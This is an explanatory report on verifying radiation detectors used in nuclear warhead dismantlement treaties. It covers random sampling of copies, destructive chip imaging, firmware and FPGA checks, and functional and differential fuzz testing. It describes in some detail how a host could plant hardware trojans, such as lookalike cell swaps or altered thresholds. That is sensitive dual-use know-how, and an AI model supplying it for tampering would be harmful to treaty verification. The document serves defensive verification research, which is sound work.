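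Marking the case does not protect anything that enters the device after the draw. The detector's template comes from a genuine warhead, so the host will not allow it in the three copies that go abroad. The limit on the sum may also change with the type of warhead. If the host can alter the template or the limit in the chosen copy, the laboratory will not detect the change, because its own samples are unaltered.

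A sample can also contain a trojan whose trigger exists only at the host's site. Running the samples in the monitoring party's laboratory would not reveal it, even after months. The laboratory has to examine how the samples are built, because a physical change is present even if the trojan is never triggered. MacArthur and colleagues suggest that the simplest useful check is whether a sample exactly matches the documented design.

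Over a long treaty, the parties may also run short of copies. After the first draw, six of the ten are spares. If the host rigged one copy, there is a 70% chance that it was not taken apart and is in service or in storage. If detectors fail and the parties replace them from storage without opening any more, a rigged copy in storage will eventually go into service. The host could speed this up by making its own detectors break down. The parties can counter this by repeating the whole draw for every replacement, but each round takes four copies, so ten copies are enough for only two rounds.

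Building more copies and watching them more closely would address most of these problems, but both cost money. MacArthur and colleagues concede in the 2012 paper that random selection, taken to extremes, "can be cumbersome and expensive", and that nobody has fully explored how much confidence the extra spending adds. They had earlier proposed reducing the cost by building the detector from modules, so that the monitoring party could take home a few modules instead of whole instruments. They illustrate this with a neutron detector made of six slabs of polyethylene. A module that fits in a suitcase is easier to ship, and its complexity matters less if the monitoring party can study it at home for as long as it wants. However, small modules are easier to lose track of during the selection, and an inspector who loses sight of one has to assume that somebody swapped it.

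### A trial with seals

The United Kingdom and Norway came closest to testing the procedure on an actual site, though with seals rather than detectors. Their earlier exercises had avoided the subject. In 2009 the host supplied all the equipment that the inspectors used in the dismantlement area, and the players assumed that both sides had checked it. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010), by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo of VERTIC, the exercises' independent observer, attributes this to the difficulties involved and adds that nobody in the exercises tried to cheat.

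They also describe a lapse that would have undermined the host's certification, because a host that leaves an inspector alone with a certified detector can no longer be sure the detector has not been tampered with. The host had too few staff to escort the inspectors and help with the technical work at the same time, so inspectors were sometimes alone and could have measured containers unsupervised. Because of a misunderstanding, the inspectors also took all the measurements themselves, although the plan gave that job to the host.

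The next exercise took place in December 2010 at a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads. The British played a host that put security first, and the Norwegians played the inspectors. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2012), the host insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment so that the inspectors could not take hidden measurements. The inspectors replied that both sides needed to trust the seals, and they agreed to try random selection.

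The host laid out seals of a type both sides had agreed on, none of which had yet been in the high-security area. The inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one off the site and analysed it destructively. The host carried the other in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors kept it in sight. Inside the storage building, the host's staff put the seals on the container and photographed them, and one inspector was allowed to come close and check them.

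The draw went well, but both sides lost sight of the seals at points on the way to the container, partly because of the route. The inspectors had to pass identity checks and searches and change into protective clothing before they reached the container. Only four could enter at a time, for at most 75 minutes, and changing clothes took up much of that. The escorts found the sealing hard to manage, and the participants called the process "awkward". The seals were small and light and had only a short way to travel, so a detector with its electronics would have been harder to watch.

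The participants thought that the selection had given both sides some confidence in the equipment. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's more cautious slides (2012) for a treaty meeting in Vienna, random selection "went some way to compensate" for the host's control of the equipment, and the way the parties moved equipment and data was unsatisfactory. The inspectors finished the exercise with low confidence in its results overall, but mainly because the host had withheld so much about the building and the container. They also couldn't judge how well a seal would work on the container, since they didn't know how it was built.

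The trial provides limited evidence about random selection. It tested whether two teams could draw, bag and carry seals under realistic security, but its stated aims did not include catching a rigged seal. The parties also did not have time to settle how they would protect the seal reader or the data it produces. A more informative trial would have one team secretly alter two of ten detectors and the other team draw, guard and open its samples. Repeating this often enough would show how far the real detection rate falls below the 53% in the table.

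A year and a half after the seal trial, MacArthur and colleagues wrote that people often invoke random selection but that "the operational practicalities are not well understood". As of 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom still described authenticating equipment to both parties' satisfaction, and then keeping custody of it, as "elaborate and time-consuming".

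## Taking chips apart and comparing them with the agreed design

Once three detectors reach its laboratory, the monitoring party can take their chips apart, which no host would allow on its own site, to check whether the silicon matches the layout both parties agreed on. Opening a chip ruins it, so the laboratory first photographs the circuit board and copies the firmware.

### From a packaged chip to a list of connections

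The laboratory first removes the chip's plastic case with acid or a milling machine to expose the die, the thin piece of silicon that carries the circuit. Too much acid eats into the metal, and a careless cut cracks the silicon. Both kinds of damage are obvious under a microscope, so they are more likely to ruin a sample than to produce a wrong answer, but a laboratory with only three samples can't lose many. Manufacturers usually mark the die with a name or part number, and a counterfeit may have the wrong marking or size.

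The transistors are in the silicon at the bottom of the die, under several layers of wiring joined by small vertical metal plugs called vias. Mirko Holler, a physicist at the Swiss Light Source, explains in *New X-ray world record* that an electron microscope can make out details a few nanometres wide, but its electrons don't travel far into the material. The microscope shows only the surface, so the laboratory has to grind or etch away one layer, photograph what lies beneath, and repeat. If one corner of the die wears down faster than the rest, a single picture will show one wiring layer in the middle and the next layer down at the edge. An analyst will notice this but can't photograph the material that is already gone.

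A laboratory can also examine a chip from the back by thinning the silicon until the undersides of the transistors' contacts appear. It then has only one surface to examine instead of one for every layer. Dorschel and colleagues recommend this approach because removing many layers in turn is expensive. But it leaves the wiring above the contacts unexamined, so a trojan that only rerouted a few wires would go unnoticed.

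Each picture covers a tiny area, so photographing a single layer can take thousands. On a chip with very fine features, a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of standard cells, and the comparison software will then probably report the hidden cells as altered. The laboratory has to clean and photograph the area again or record those cells as unchecked, because routinely ignoring dirty patches would leave parts of every chip uninspected.

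Software then joins the pictures into one large image. Some pictures come out slightly stretched or rotated, and a misplaced seam can make a wire look cut in two or joined to its neighbour. These errors lie in a line along the seam. Analysts can usually distinguish them from a trojan, because there is no reason for a trojan's changes to follow the seams.

The next step is to turn the image into a circuit. On the transistor layer, software can recognise each standard cell by the pattern of its contacts. On the wiring layers it has to trace the outline of every wire, which Dorschel and colleagues describe as a harder problem that is still being researched. A missed via leaves a wire that leads nowhere, and a stray bright spot can create a nonsensical connection. Combining all the layers gives a netlist of the chip as the foundry built it.

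The laboratory can now compare the images with the agreed layout cell by cell, and the extracted netlist with the agreed one. The two netlists may implement the same function differently, so equivalence checking helps with the second comparison. As Behnam describes the method, a program feeds the same inputs to both circuits and connects each pair of corresponding outputs to a gate that gives a 1 if they differ. It then searches for any input that produces a 1. If it can prove that none exists, the circuits behave identically.

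Most imaging errors produce false differences between the chip and the agreed design, which an analyst can clear up by going back to the photograph. The dangerous error is missing an altered cell because it looks like the correct one.

### Forty planted changes

In *Red team vs. blue team* (2023), Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues in Germany measured how often inspectors make each kind of mistake. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes their method. Moos had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the finished chips and the design files. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means finer features.

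Nobody could add a trojan to a chip that already existed, so Moos made 40 changes to the design files instead. Each change created a mismatch between the chip and its file, as tampering by a foundry would. His colleagues prepared the chips, took several thousand pictures of the lowest layers and searched for differences without knowing what or where they were.

They found 37 of the 40, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, roughly one per 3,000.

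Dorschel and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original study, analysed the same images again in 2026 with a new method. They give results for 24 of the changes, in which Moos had replaced one standard cell with another:

| Chip generation | Swapped cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
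| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The other 16 changes seem to have involved filler cells, which fill gaps in the layout and do nothing. The team must have found all 16, because the three changes it missed were all swaps. Yang and colleagues expected visual inspection to miss the single gate they had added to a processor, but the experiment suggests that software comparing the chip with the agreed layout would probably find it.

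Brotz has proposed scoring a comparison method by two rates, how often it passes an unaltered design and how often it flags an altered one. The 2023 method flagged 92.5% of the changes, but it also raised at least six false alarms on each of the four chips. It would therefore never have passed an unaltered chip if it had to pass or fail the chip as a whole, so a person has to check every flagged cell. Checking even the 343 alarms on the 28-nanometre chip would take less than six hours at a minute each. Dust or a bad seam will explain many of the alarms.

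The experiment is a limited guide to treaty inspection. It covered only the lowest layers, so it did not test detection of changes to the wiring. Moos also chose his replacement cells more or less at random, whereas a foundry that expected an inspection would choose the replacements that are hardest to see.

### Cells that look alike

Puschner's team attributed the misses partly to blurred pictures and hoped that better microscopes and a clean room would help. Dorschel and colleagues tested whether the cells themselves caused the misses. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then compared pairs of cells of the same width but with different functions. The score for a pair is the number of matching vias divided by the total number of distinct vias in the two cells. If twelve of sixteen match,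 the score is 0.75, and a score of 1 means that the two cells look identical.

The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library scored 1, as did one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. The highest score in the 65-nanometre library was 0.97. In most of the lookalike pairs, one cell outputs a 1 whenever the other outputs a 0. A sharper picture of the same surface would not distinguish them. Removing layers from the front would distinguish some pairs, but others have their contacts in the same places and would still look the same.

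To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers modified the design of a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture either chip. The change has no trigger, so the first test program that succeeded in a forbidden operation would expose it. The researchers acknowledge that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps. In the radiation detector, a swapped cell that reversed the lamp would show up the first time anybody tested the detector with the wrong source. Such a swap is therefore most useful to an attacker in a function that nobody thinks to test.

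The laboratory could check the lookalike cells by another method, but how much work that takes depends heavily on the chip. The 40-nanometre chip contained only 31 cells of the two types that look identical, while the 28-nanometre chip contained about 9,600 cells of the nine types in its five lookalike pairs.

It is easier to keep such cells out of the design. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software not to use the nine types, and the resulting 28-nanometre processor was 0.013% larger and 0.047% slower. A foundry could still swap in one of the banned cells, but that cell would no longer resemble any the design permits. Two states that commission their own chip could test the foundry's library and then write such a ban into the agreed design, but they couldn't do this for a processor from a catalogue.

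The new method isn't better on every chip. It raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip because bright blemishes in the pictures looked like vias. The researchers recommend using it together with the old method, which worked well on those pictures.

Dorschel and colleagues also recorded how long the work took on an ordinary laptop. The 90-nanometre chip took about five hours, including two or three hours of manual work. The 28-nanometre chip took more than 25 hours, mostly because its noisier images required a slower program to find the vias. These times exclude preparing and photographing the chip. They give no price for those steps, but mention expensive equipment and long operator hours.

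Finer features also require many more images. Halving the size of the smallest detail quadruples the pixels needed to cover the same area, so a square millimetre at 28 nanometres needs about ten times as many as at 90. Advanced chips now have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. A simple detector doesn't need such a chip, and the effort of inspecting one is a good reason to avoid it.

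### Seeing changes in doping

Neither Bochum method checks for changes in doping, such as those Becker and colleagues used to cripple a random number generator. Sugawara's team could see doping with an electron microscope, but needed up to 16 times as many pictures as for a wiring layer. Dorschel and colleagues left doping out of their study because a foundry that can change its process at will has almost unlimited ways to cheat. They doubt that a laboratory could get good pictures of the doping across an entire die without great cost and difficulty, and suggest keeping the technique for cases that justify the expense.

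If imaging a wiring layer takes 1,000 pictures, imaging the doping could take 16,000. If the main worry is a change in the masks, the laboratory could divide this work by examining a different third of the die in each of the three copies, because a mask change would be in all three. This would be a poor way to look for a change that someone made to only one copy.

Another option is to examine only the circuits that matter most, such as those that compare the tallies with the template or generate random numbers. The monitoring party should not tell the host in advance which areas it will examine. Even then, an attacker can guess that a laboratory short of time will look at the comparison circuit first.

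Joint oversight of the masks would also catch some doping changes before production. A foundry implants each dopant through openings defined by a mask, so changing the doping of selected transistors, as Becker and colleagues did in their design, would normally require an altered mask.

### X-ray images of an unopened circuit

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle they can reveal every layer without removing any. The sharpest images come from ptychography, in which a narrow beam scans the sample in overlapping spots and a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each one. A computer then works out what structure would scatter them that way. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

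Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre-generation chip at a record resolution of 4 nanometres, as Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports. Earlier work had typically reached about 15 nanometres. They replaced each long exposure with a series of short ones, which let them correct for a slight wobble in the beam. The scan took 40 hours. An upgrade to the Swiss Light Source, the particle accelerator that produced the X-rays, could in theory cut this to one hour.

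*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* reports a speed of 14,000 resolution elements a second, 170 times faster than before. At that speed, a 40-hour scan would cover about two billion cubes, each 4 nanometres wide, which together would fill a cube about five micrometres wide. Covering one square millimetre to the same depth would take 40,000 such scans, or about 180 years. At one hour per scan, it would still take four and a half years.

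Older chips are much easier to inspect because they don't need such fine detail. At a resolution of 20 nanometres, the same volume contains 125 times fewer cubes, and at the same speed the square millimetre would take about a year and a half. As the resolution gets finer, X-ray work grows with the cube, while electron microscopy of a single surface grows with the square, so shrinking features slow X-ray inspection more.

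Making these images can also require cutting the chip. The sample has to rotate in the beam, and a chip is so much wider than it is thick that it blocks too many X-rays when edge-on. Researchers have often cut out a tiny pillar and scanned that instead. Laminography avoids this by tilting the axis of rotation so that the beam never passes through the chip edgeways. Nikitin, Mittone and colleagues (2025) describe such an instrument at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States in *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope*. Combined with ptychography, laminography has reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a 16-nanometre chip, according to *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023). Such a scan takes roughly a million exposures, with several hundred beam positions at each of a few thousand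 angles. The machine learning method in the 2023 paper makes the later computing up to 9.57 times faster, but it does not shorten the exposures.

Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) produced the most useful result for treaty inspectors, using laminography with a zoom to correctly recover the connections between the metal layers. X-rays could therefore cover the wiring that an inspection from the back of the chip misses. They are unlikely to help with doping, because it replaces at most a few silicon atoms in a hundred and hardly changes how the material scatters X-rays.

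Work on machines that fit in an ordinary laboratory is less advanced. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (2023), Levine, Alpert and colleagues imaged part of a 130-nanometre chip without cutting it out. Sandia took part, so at least one weapons laboratory has the technique. The team had to put a layer of platinum on the wafer to generate the X-rays, which would be hard to accept on a detector going into service. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) shows how quickly such machines are improving. The researchers imaged 160-nanometre features in a sample that had previously taken about 240 hours in the same machine. They still say the chip industry has no great options for fast, in-house X-ray imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres.

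Ordinary commercial chips also need preparation before scanning. For *BeST* (2026), researchers exposed the die of a 40-nanometre microcontroller, a small processor of the kind a detector might use, and thinned it from the back. They then scanned part of the chip at a German accelerator.

The monitoring party can already destroy its own three copies, so X-rays would be most useful for checking the copy that goes into service. The parties would have to let that copy leave the host's custody and travel to an accelerator, perhaps in a third country, and make sure that the radiation had not damaged its transistors. For now, X-ray imaging is better suited to examining small areas of a sample that the laboratory was going to destroy anyway.

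### Circuit boards and firmware

Boards are easier to check than chips, partly because their features are thousands of times larger. An ordinary X-ray machine shows the copper tracks inside a board. Brotz describes two ways to compare such an object with a reference. An exact comparison tests whether it is the same as a copy the parties already trust. A functional comparison tests whether it does everything the reference calls for and nothing more. Inspectors need the functional comparison when no trusted copy exists yet.

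His scheme uses the two methods in sequence. The laboratory would first check a finished detector board against the agreed layout, following its tracks and identifying each part. Once satisfied, it can use that board as the reference for all the others, as Brotz showed in slides for a 2019 conference. The later checks are much faster, but they depend entirely on the first. If the inspectors overlook an extra part on the first board, they will expect to see it on every other board.

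Two untampered boards are never exactly alike, because solder flows differently each time and the assembler may have used parts from several batches, so inspectors have to decide in advance which differences matter. A photograph also can't show whether a part that looks like a capacitor is one, so inspectors would need to measure the smaller parts electrically and open a few chosen at random. One advantage of Kowitt and colleagues' neutron counter is that it has few enough parts for inspectors to check a reasonable share of them this way.

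Firmware allows an exact comparison. The parties review the source code, translate it into machine code with a compiler they both accept, and keep the result as a golden copy. The laboratory then reads the firmware out of each detector and checks that every bit matches. It can also compare hashes, short numbers calculated from a whole file that almost certainly change if any bit does. The comparison would reveal a single altered digit in the limit for the green lamp, a change too small for most tests of the working device to detect.

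Getting a true copy of the firmware out of the device is harder than comparing it with the agreed version. If the laboratory has the detector send its own program, a rigged processor can send the clean version while running another. The inspectors should instead remove the memory chip and read it with their own equipment. The memory chip could also be rigged to return different data to a reader than to the processor, so it should be among the chips taken apart. Many microcontrollers keep the program on the same die as the processor, where it can only be read through the chip's own circuits. An ordinary microscope picture of the die doesn't show the program, because flash memory stores each bit as an electrical charge. The parties can avoid this problem by specifying a separate memory chip.

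An exact match covers only what is the same in all ten detectors, so it excludes the template. The parties should store the template in a separate memory from the program, so that any difference in the program memory means something is wrong.

### Programmable chips

*Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems* (Brotz and Hymel, 2016) starts from the conventional view that more complex equipment is harder to authenticate, which would make the processor the hardest part. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), a joint presentation by Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, compares three options the parties could choose. A custom chip has the fewest unwanted functions but costs the most, a general-purpose processor has the most unwanted functions but costs the least, and a field-programmable gate array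 (FPGA) lies between them.

A customer sets up an FPGA by loading a file, called the bitfile, that connects the chip's circuits. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* therefore treats the security of the manufacturer's silicon and the security of the customer's design as separate problems.

The detector's design would go through three translations. The parties write code that describes the counting and comparing, software turns the code into a netlist, and more software turns the netlist into a bitfile. Brotz would compare each result with the one before it, starting from the agreed requirements. He warns that tools for such functional comparisons are often still being researched or don't exist, and that even good ones leave some doubt. The last comparison is particularly difficult because FPGA manufacturers generally don't publish their bitfile formats. Once the parties trust a bitfile, however,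 they can compare it bit by bit with the one in every detector.

Inspecting an FPGA's silicon takes the same work as inspecting any other chip's, but the manufacturer is unlikely to hand over the layout, so the parties would have to compare several FPGAs with one another. That comparison would not have exposed the test interface in the ProASIC3. But an FPGA's foundry, unlike a custom chip's, makes the same silicon for thousands of customers and doesn't know where on the chip the detector's lamp circuit will end up, so it would have trouble planting a trojan that affects only the lamp.

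Somebody could also load a different design after the inspection. One of the four things Sandia and the Atomic Weapons Establishment name for the inspecting party to check is that nobody alters the system at any point in its operation. Reading out the configuration to check it would open a route into a chip that handles secret data, which the host will not like. Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* (2019) avoids this by adding a small verifier circuit to the design. The FPGA and an outside device share a key, which sets the starting point of a sequence that both then generate. The two sequences agree as long as the FPGA runs the approved configuration. An attacker would try to copy the verifier circuit into an altered design, so the method is only as good as its protection against copying. It also assumes that the chip's hardware has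 not been tampered with.

*FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a joint report by the two laboratories, deals mainly with equipment the host supplies to inspectors, but says its conclusions should also apply to equipment the inspectors supply.

### When the reference copy is missing or suspect

All of these comparisons are only as reliable as the laboratory's reference, which for a custom chip is the layout file. Each party should keep its own copy from before the file went to the foundry, since a copy requested from the foundry later might already contain the trojan. Dorschel and colleagues recommend protecting the file against changes on its way to the factory and recording every edit. If both parties also record the file's hash when they agree on it, neither can later replace the file unnoticed.

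Even a chip without a Trojan will not match the design file perfectly, because foundries routinely add small shapes to keep the layers flat and adjust outlines so that they print properly. Foundries also often keep the inner details of their standard cells secret, so the reference drawing of a cell may have to come from the firm under suspicion. The method of Dorschel and colleagues partly avoids this problem by learning what each type of cell looks like from the chip itself. It takes a majority vote among cells of the same type, so if a foundry alters a few out of thousands, the altered ones stand out. The vote fails if the foundry alters most cells of one type, and it is unreliable for rare types. The closest pair in the 65-nanometre library appeared only five times on the chip.

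For a processor bought from a catalogue, the parties can compare copies from different years and suppliers, which may reveal a recent change. They can also try to create the missing reference design by extracting the circuit from a sample and working out what it does. This is realistic for an old chip like the 6502, and each party could do it separately and compare results. For a modern processor, the extraction would produce millions of unlabelled gates, each of which somebody would have to explain.

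Under MacArthur and colleagues' procedure, each party receives a gold copy that it can use to spot later changes to the other copies. But if the chips in the gold copies come from the same masks as the rest, they also contain any trojan in those masks. To compare the dies, a laboratory has to destroy its gold copy, which leaves it with only the pictures. The party that makes the copies could also rig them. Brotz counts even shop-bought equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, and the same caution makes sense for a gold copy.

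Both Bochum studies assume the agreed design is free of Trojans, so their results don't apply to a chip that one party designed alone.

The laboratory may also need to prove what it found. Suppose the monitoring party reports an extra gate in one of its three detectors. The host can claim that the laboratory altered the pictures or opened a different chip, and the analysis has destroyed the chip, so nobody can check it again. The parties could open one of the six sealed spares together, which would settle the dispute if every copy contains the trojan. But if the host rigged only two of the ten, the spares may all be clean. The monitoring party would do better to stop work as soon as it sees something suspicious and invite the host to watch the rest while some of the chip remains.

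## Testing the working device

The detector that will measure the warhead has to stay intact, so its contents must be inferred from its output. The monitoring party can have it measure test objects and compare its behaviour with that of another copy. The monitoring party also has to work on the host's site, with the host watching.

### Known sources and who owns them

A functional test checks whether a device gives the right answer for an object whose properties the tester already knows. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the Questions*, rank a complete functional test as the strongest form of authentication, if feasible. Unlike a laboratory inspection, it examines the device that will go into service. Kouzes and Fuller say such a test can show that a system is badly designed, wrongly built or broken, but cannot reveal a hidden feature that somebody triggers selectively.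 The two views differ less than they seem to, because a complete test would have to include the trigger.

Testers normally try an instrument on a source that is new to both the instrument and its designer. MacArthur and colleagues explain that this is hard at a weapons site because the device is built to measure kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can't bring with them. The host would have to own the test objects, and the monitoring party would have to trust them. MacArthur's group considers this possible, "although not simple". Kouzes and Fuller suggest that the monitoring party first check each source on a separate instrument that shows all the data. That works for a non-sensitive source, but the host won't allow it for an object that closely resembles a warhead.

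Keeping the host from knowing which test object is in place is even harder, and MacArthur and colleagues could not think of a way to do it. If the host can use a hidden signal to switch the detector between honest and rigged behaviour, it can leave the detector honest when it knows the container holds a test object that should fail, and the red lamp will come on. It can then switch to the rigged behaviour when the fake warhead arrives.

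Kouzes and Fuller propose that the monitoring party choose test sources at random, which at least stops the host from preparing for a particular one. The inspectors should draw lots rather than pick a source themselves, because the host could influence their choice. Hauck and colleagues cite research on stage magicians, who can steer people towards an object by controlling how it is presented and how long they have to choose. People then invent reasons for a choice that was not really theirs.

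MacArthur and colleagues also suggest a pulse generator, which would send artificial neutron or gamma-ray signals into the electronics. The operator could switch between signals without moving any nuclear material. The generator would test everything except the detectors themselves (in the example, the sodium iodide crystal and the photomultiplier). Kouzes and Fuller had proposed a similar method in 2001, using pulses recorded from a comparable system. A rigged processor might still recognise an artificial signal if it were too regular, since real gamma rays arrive at random intervals. As of 2012, according to the Los Alamos paper, nobody had examined either generators or isotopic sources in detail for this purpose.

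A generator could also supply an object that only just fails, which is the most useful kind of test. Suppose the detector's limit is 50 and a trojan changes one binary digit to make it 4,146. Suppose also that the template spreads its 262,144 counts evenly over the twelve bins, about 21,845 in each. An object whose spectrum matches the template except that 5% of one bin's counts fall in another gives a sum of about 109, so it should fail but would now pass. A common laboratory source such as caesium-137 has a completely different spectrum and could easily give a sum above 100,000, which fails under either limit, so a test with caesium alone would miss the change. The monitoring party can't know which objects would only just fail against a secret template, so the parties would have to load one that isn't secret for the test.

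### The odds of setting off a trigger

A tester who can feed patterns directly into a chip can try every value of a short trigger. At a billion patterns a second, testing all the values of 32 signals takes about four seconds, and testing those of 48 signals takes just over three days. Testing the 64 signals in the earlier example would take 2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ seconds, or 584 years, and a week of testing would cover about one pattern in 30,000.

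Testing is much slower on the host's site, where each measurement takes two to three minutes and an eight-hour day allows about 160. If one measurement in a thousand met the trigger's condition, a day of testing would have an 85% chance of missing it. The monitoring party would need almost 3,000 measurements, or about 19 working days, for a 95% chance of setting off the trigger.

Engineers can improve these odds off-site with vector testing, in which they feed a chip carefully chosen combinations of inputs and compare the outputs with those expected from its design. Kouzes, Hansen and Pitts (2002), in *Introduction to Methods Demonstrations for Authentication*, say this can give adequate confidence, but only with detailed design documents, which the host would have to provide. When they asked eight equipment vendors for detailed documents, only two were willing even to start on a confidentiality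 agreement.

*COVERT* (2026) describes a method that needs no trusted chip and uses a language model to write test programs that provoke rare events inside a processor. On two open-source processors, the programs reached more than 80% of the triggers built from the rarest 5% of events, far more than random testing could be expected to reach. The method covers only triggers made from digital events, so it would not help with one that responds to the mains voltage or to a particular mixture of gamma rays.

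Functional tests are generally considered a poor way to find hidden features, but *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) notes that a test can expose one if the host has to supply the trigger signal during the test. In *Challenge Measurements for Authentication*, Pitts (2009) proposed challenge measurements to detect hidden switches behind an information barrier. In the detector example, the monitoring party might demand a test immediately after the real measurement, with something in the container that the detector should reject. A trojan that stays active for a fixed hour would then light the green lamp for the wrong object. A host that can turn the trojan off at once would avoid detection, so the parties should also shield the device against incoming signals.

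### Random settings before and after

The tests above compare the device's answers with the correct ones. Vavrek and colleagues instead check whether its behaviour has changed. Since the late 1980s, programmers have looked for bugs by feeding programs random input, called fuzz, and noting when the programs crash. Differential fuzz testing compares the outputs of two versions of a program given the same random input.

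To adapt this method to a radiation detector, the inspector records the detector's spectrum at a series of random settings before handing it to the host. After the host returns it, the inspector repeats the series and compares each spectrum with the earlier one at the same setting. The host must not know the settings or have a chance to undo its tampering before the second series. The radiation source stays the same, and only the detector's settings and clock vary.

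Radioactive decay is random, so two spectra from an untouched detector never match exactly. The researchers used this measure of the difference:

D = (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

Here pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in channel j before and after, and J is the number of channels, 1,024 in their instrument. If the spectra differ only by chance, D is about 1. A much larger value means something has changed.

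Their detector was a four-inch cube of sodium iodide connected to a small computer, with a weak caesium-137 source nearby. Each 50-minute series consisted of 100 measurements of 30 seconds, with random values for the gain (the amplification of the pulses) and the pulse width. They hid two kinds of tampering in a software library that the measurement program loads, where inspecting the program's own source code would not reveal them.

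One trick was to count a random tenth of the gamma rays twice, but only between two and three in the afternoon. The researchers set the clock to random times between one and four, so about a third of the measurements should have fallen in the active hour. In the second series, 38 of the 100 measurements exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, while a series on the untampered detector produced no alarms. With one measurement in three affected, ten measurements, or five minutes of testing, would miss the tampering less than 2% of the time.

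A real inspector might not know which hours to try. If the trojan were active for one hour a week and the inspector set the clock to random times throughout the week, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of 100 measurements fell in that hour. Raising this to 95% would take about 500 measurements, or a little over four hours.

In the other tampering, the software compared the total count with the number it expected from a genuine item, then added or dropped counts to close the gap. Unusual settings also change the total, so the software altered spectra even when the source was genuine. Of the 100 measurements, 70 exceeded the threshold, which the researchers had to set higher this time, at 4, because the untampered detector seemed to have drifted more between the two series. Even so, the first measurement on the untampered detector set off a false alarm, possibly because the equipment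 had just started up.

Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that a trojan that activates only when it detects plutonium or weapons-grade uranium would not respond to caesium, so inspectors might need uranium and plutonium sources, which are harder to handle. They also note that the photomultiplier's amplification changes with temperature. They ran both series in the same place within a few hours, but in a real inspection the two might be months apart and in different countries. A circuit that corrected for temperature would help, but it would also give the host something else to tamper with.

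Small thefts are also difficult to detect. Because of counting statistics, showing a 1% change as clearly as a 10% change takes about a hundred times as many gamma rays. Each 30-second measurement would take 50 minutes, and the whole series would take more than three days, during which the temperature would probably drift.

The method also fits poorly with the detector in ten copies. Vavrek and colleagues warn that it may be of limited use behind an information barrier, which typically reduces a measurement to between one and six bits. They add that warhead detectors have few adjustable settings by design. A green or red lamp can't show that a spectrum has grown by a tenth, so the inspectors would have to run both series in open mode and would miss any tampering confined to secure mode. The host also won't return a detector that has measured a warhead, so the inspectors would have to run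 the second series before that measurement.

### A trusted detector for comparison

An inspector who thinks of a new kind of tampering after a detector has been deployed can't go back and record a baseline at the settings that would reveal it. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, avoid this problem by running the same random series of settings on the suspect detector and on a trusted reference copy in the inspector's laboratory. This would also work for detectors that were deployed before anyone recorded a baseline.

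The researchers used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, including one detector that dated from 1985 or earlier. Untampered detectors differed even after the researchers had calibrated each one with a europium source. Comparisons between them mostly gave D values between about 3 and 15, whereas comparing a detector with itself gave about 0.6. A fixed threshold of 2 or 4 would have raised a false alarm almost every time two different detectors were compared.

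The tampering was active only on Sundays and duplicated half the gamma rays. The clock was set to random times over the previous week, so about one measurement in seven should have been affected. When the results were plotted against pulse width, the clean ones formed a curve and the affected ones sat clearly above it. This method worked for every pair of detectors compared, including pairs from different manufacturers. The affected results were hard to pick out when plotted in the order of measurement or against the gain.

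Duplicating half the counts is a crude form of tampering, though. By the formula for D, duplicating a tenth would raise D by only about a twentieth as much, which could be lost in the normal scatter between detectors. Li and colleagues have not yet measured how well the method detects smaller changes. They also found the affected points by eye, and a host accused of cheating would want a rule that both parties had agreed beforehand. Damage or ageing could also raise D, so an alarm would justify investigating but wouldn't prove tampering.

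### Power, timing and emissions

The monitoring party can also compare a working device's electrical behavior with that of a chip it trusts. Transistors draw current when they switch and leak a little when idle, so an added circuit uses extra power. Its connections slightly slow the signals on the wires it taps, and changing currents give off electromagnetic fields that a probe held over the chip can pick up. Testers call power use, signal delay and electromagnetic emissions side channels, and they record one or more of them to look for differences between the two chips.

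Measuring a device's power use may reveal a trojan without triggering it. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) distinguishes a dormant trojan, which may leave a faint trace in the power use, from an active one, which changes it much more.

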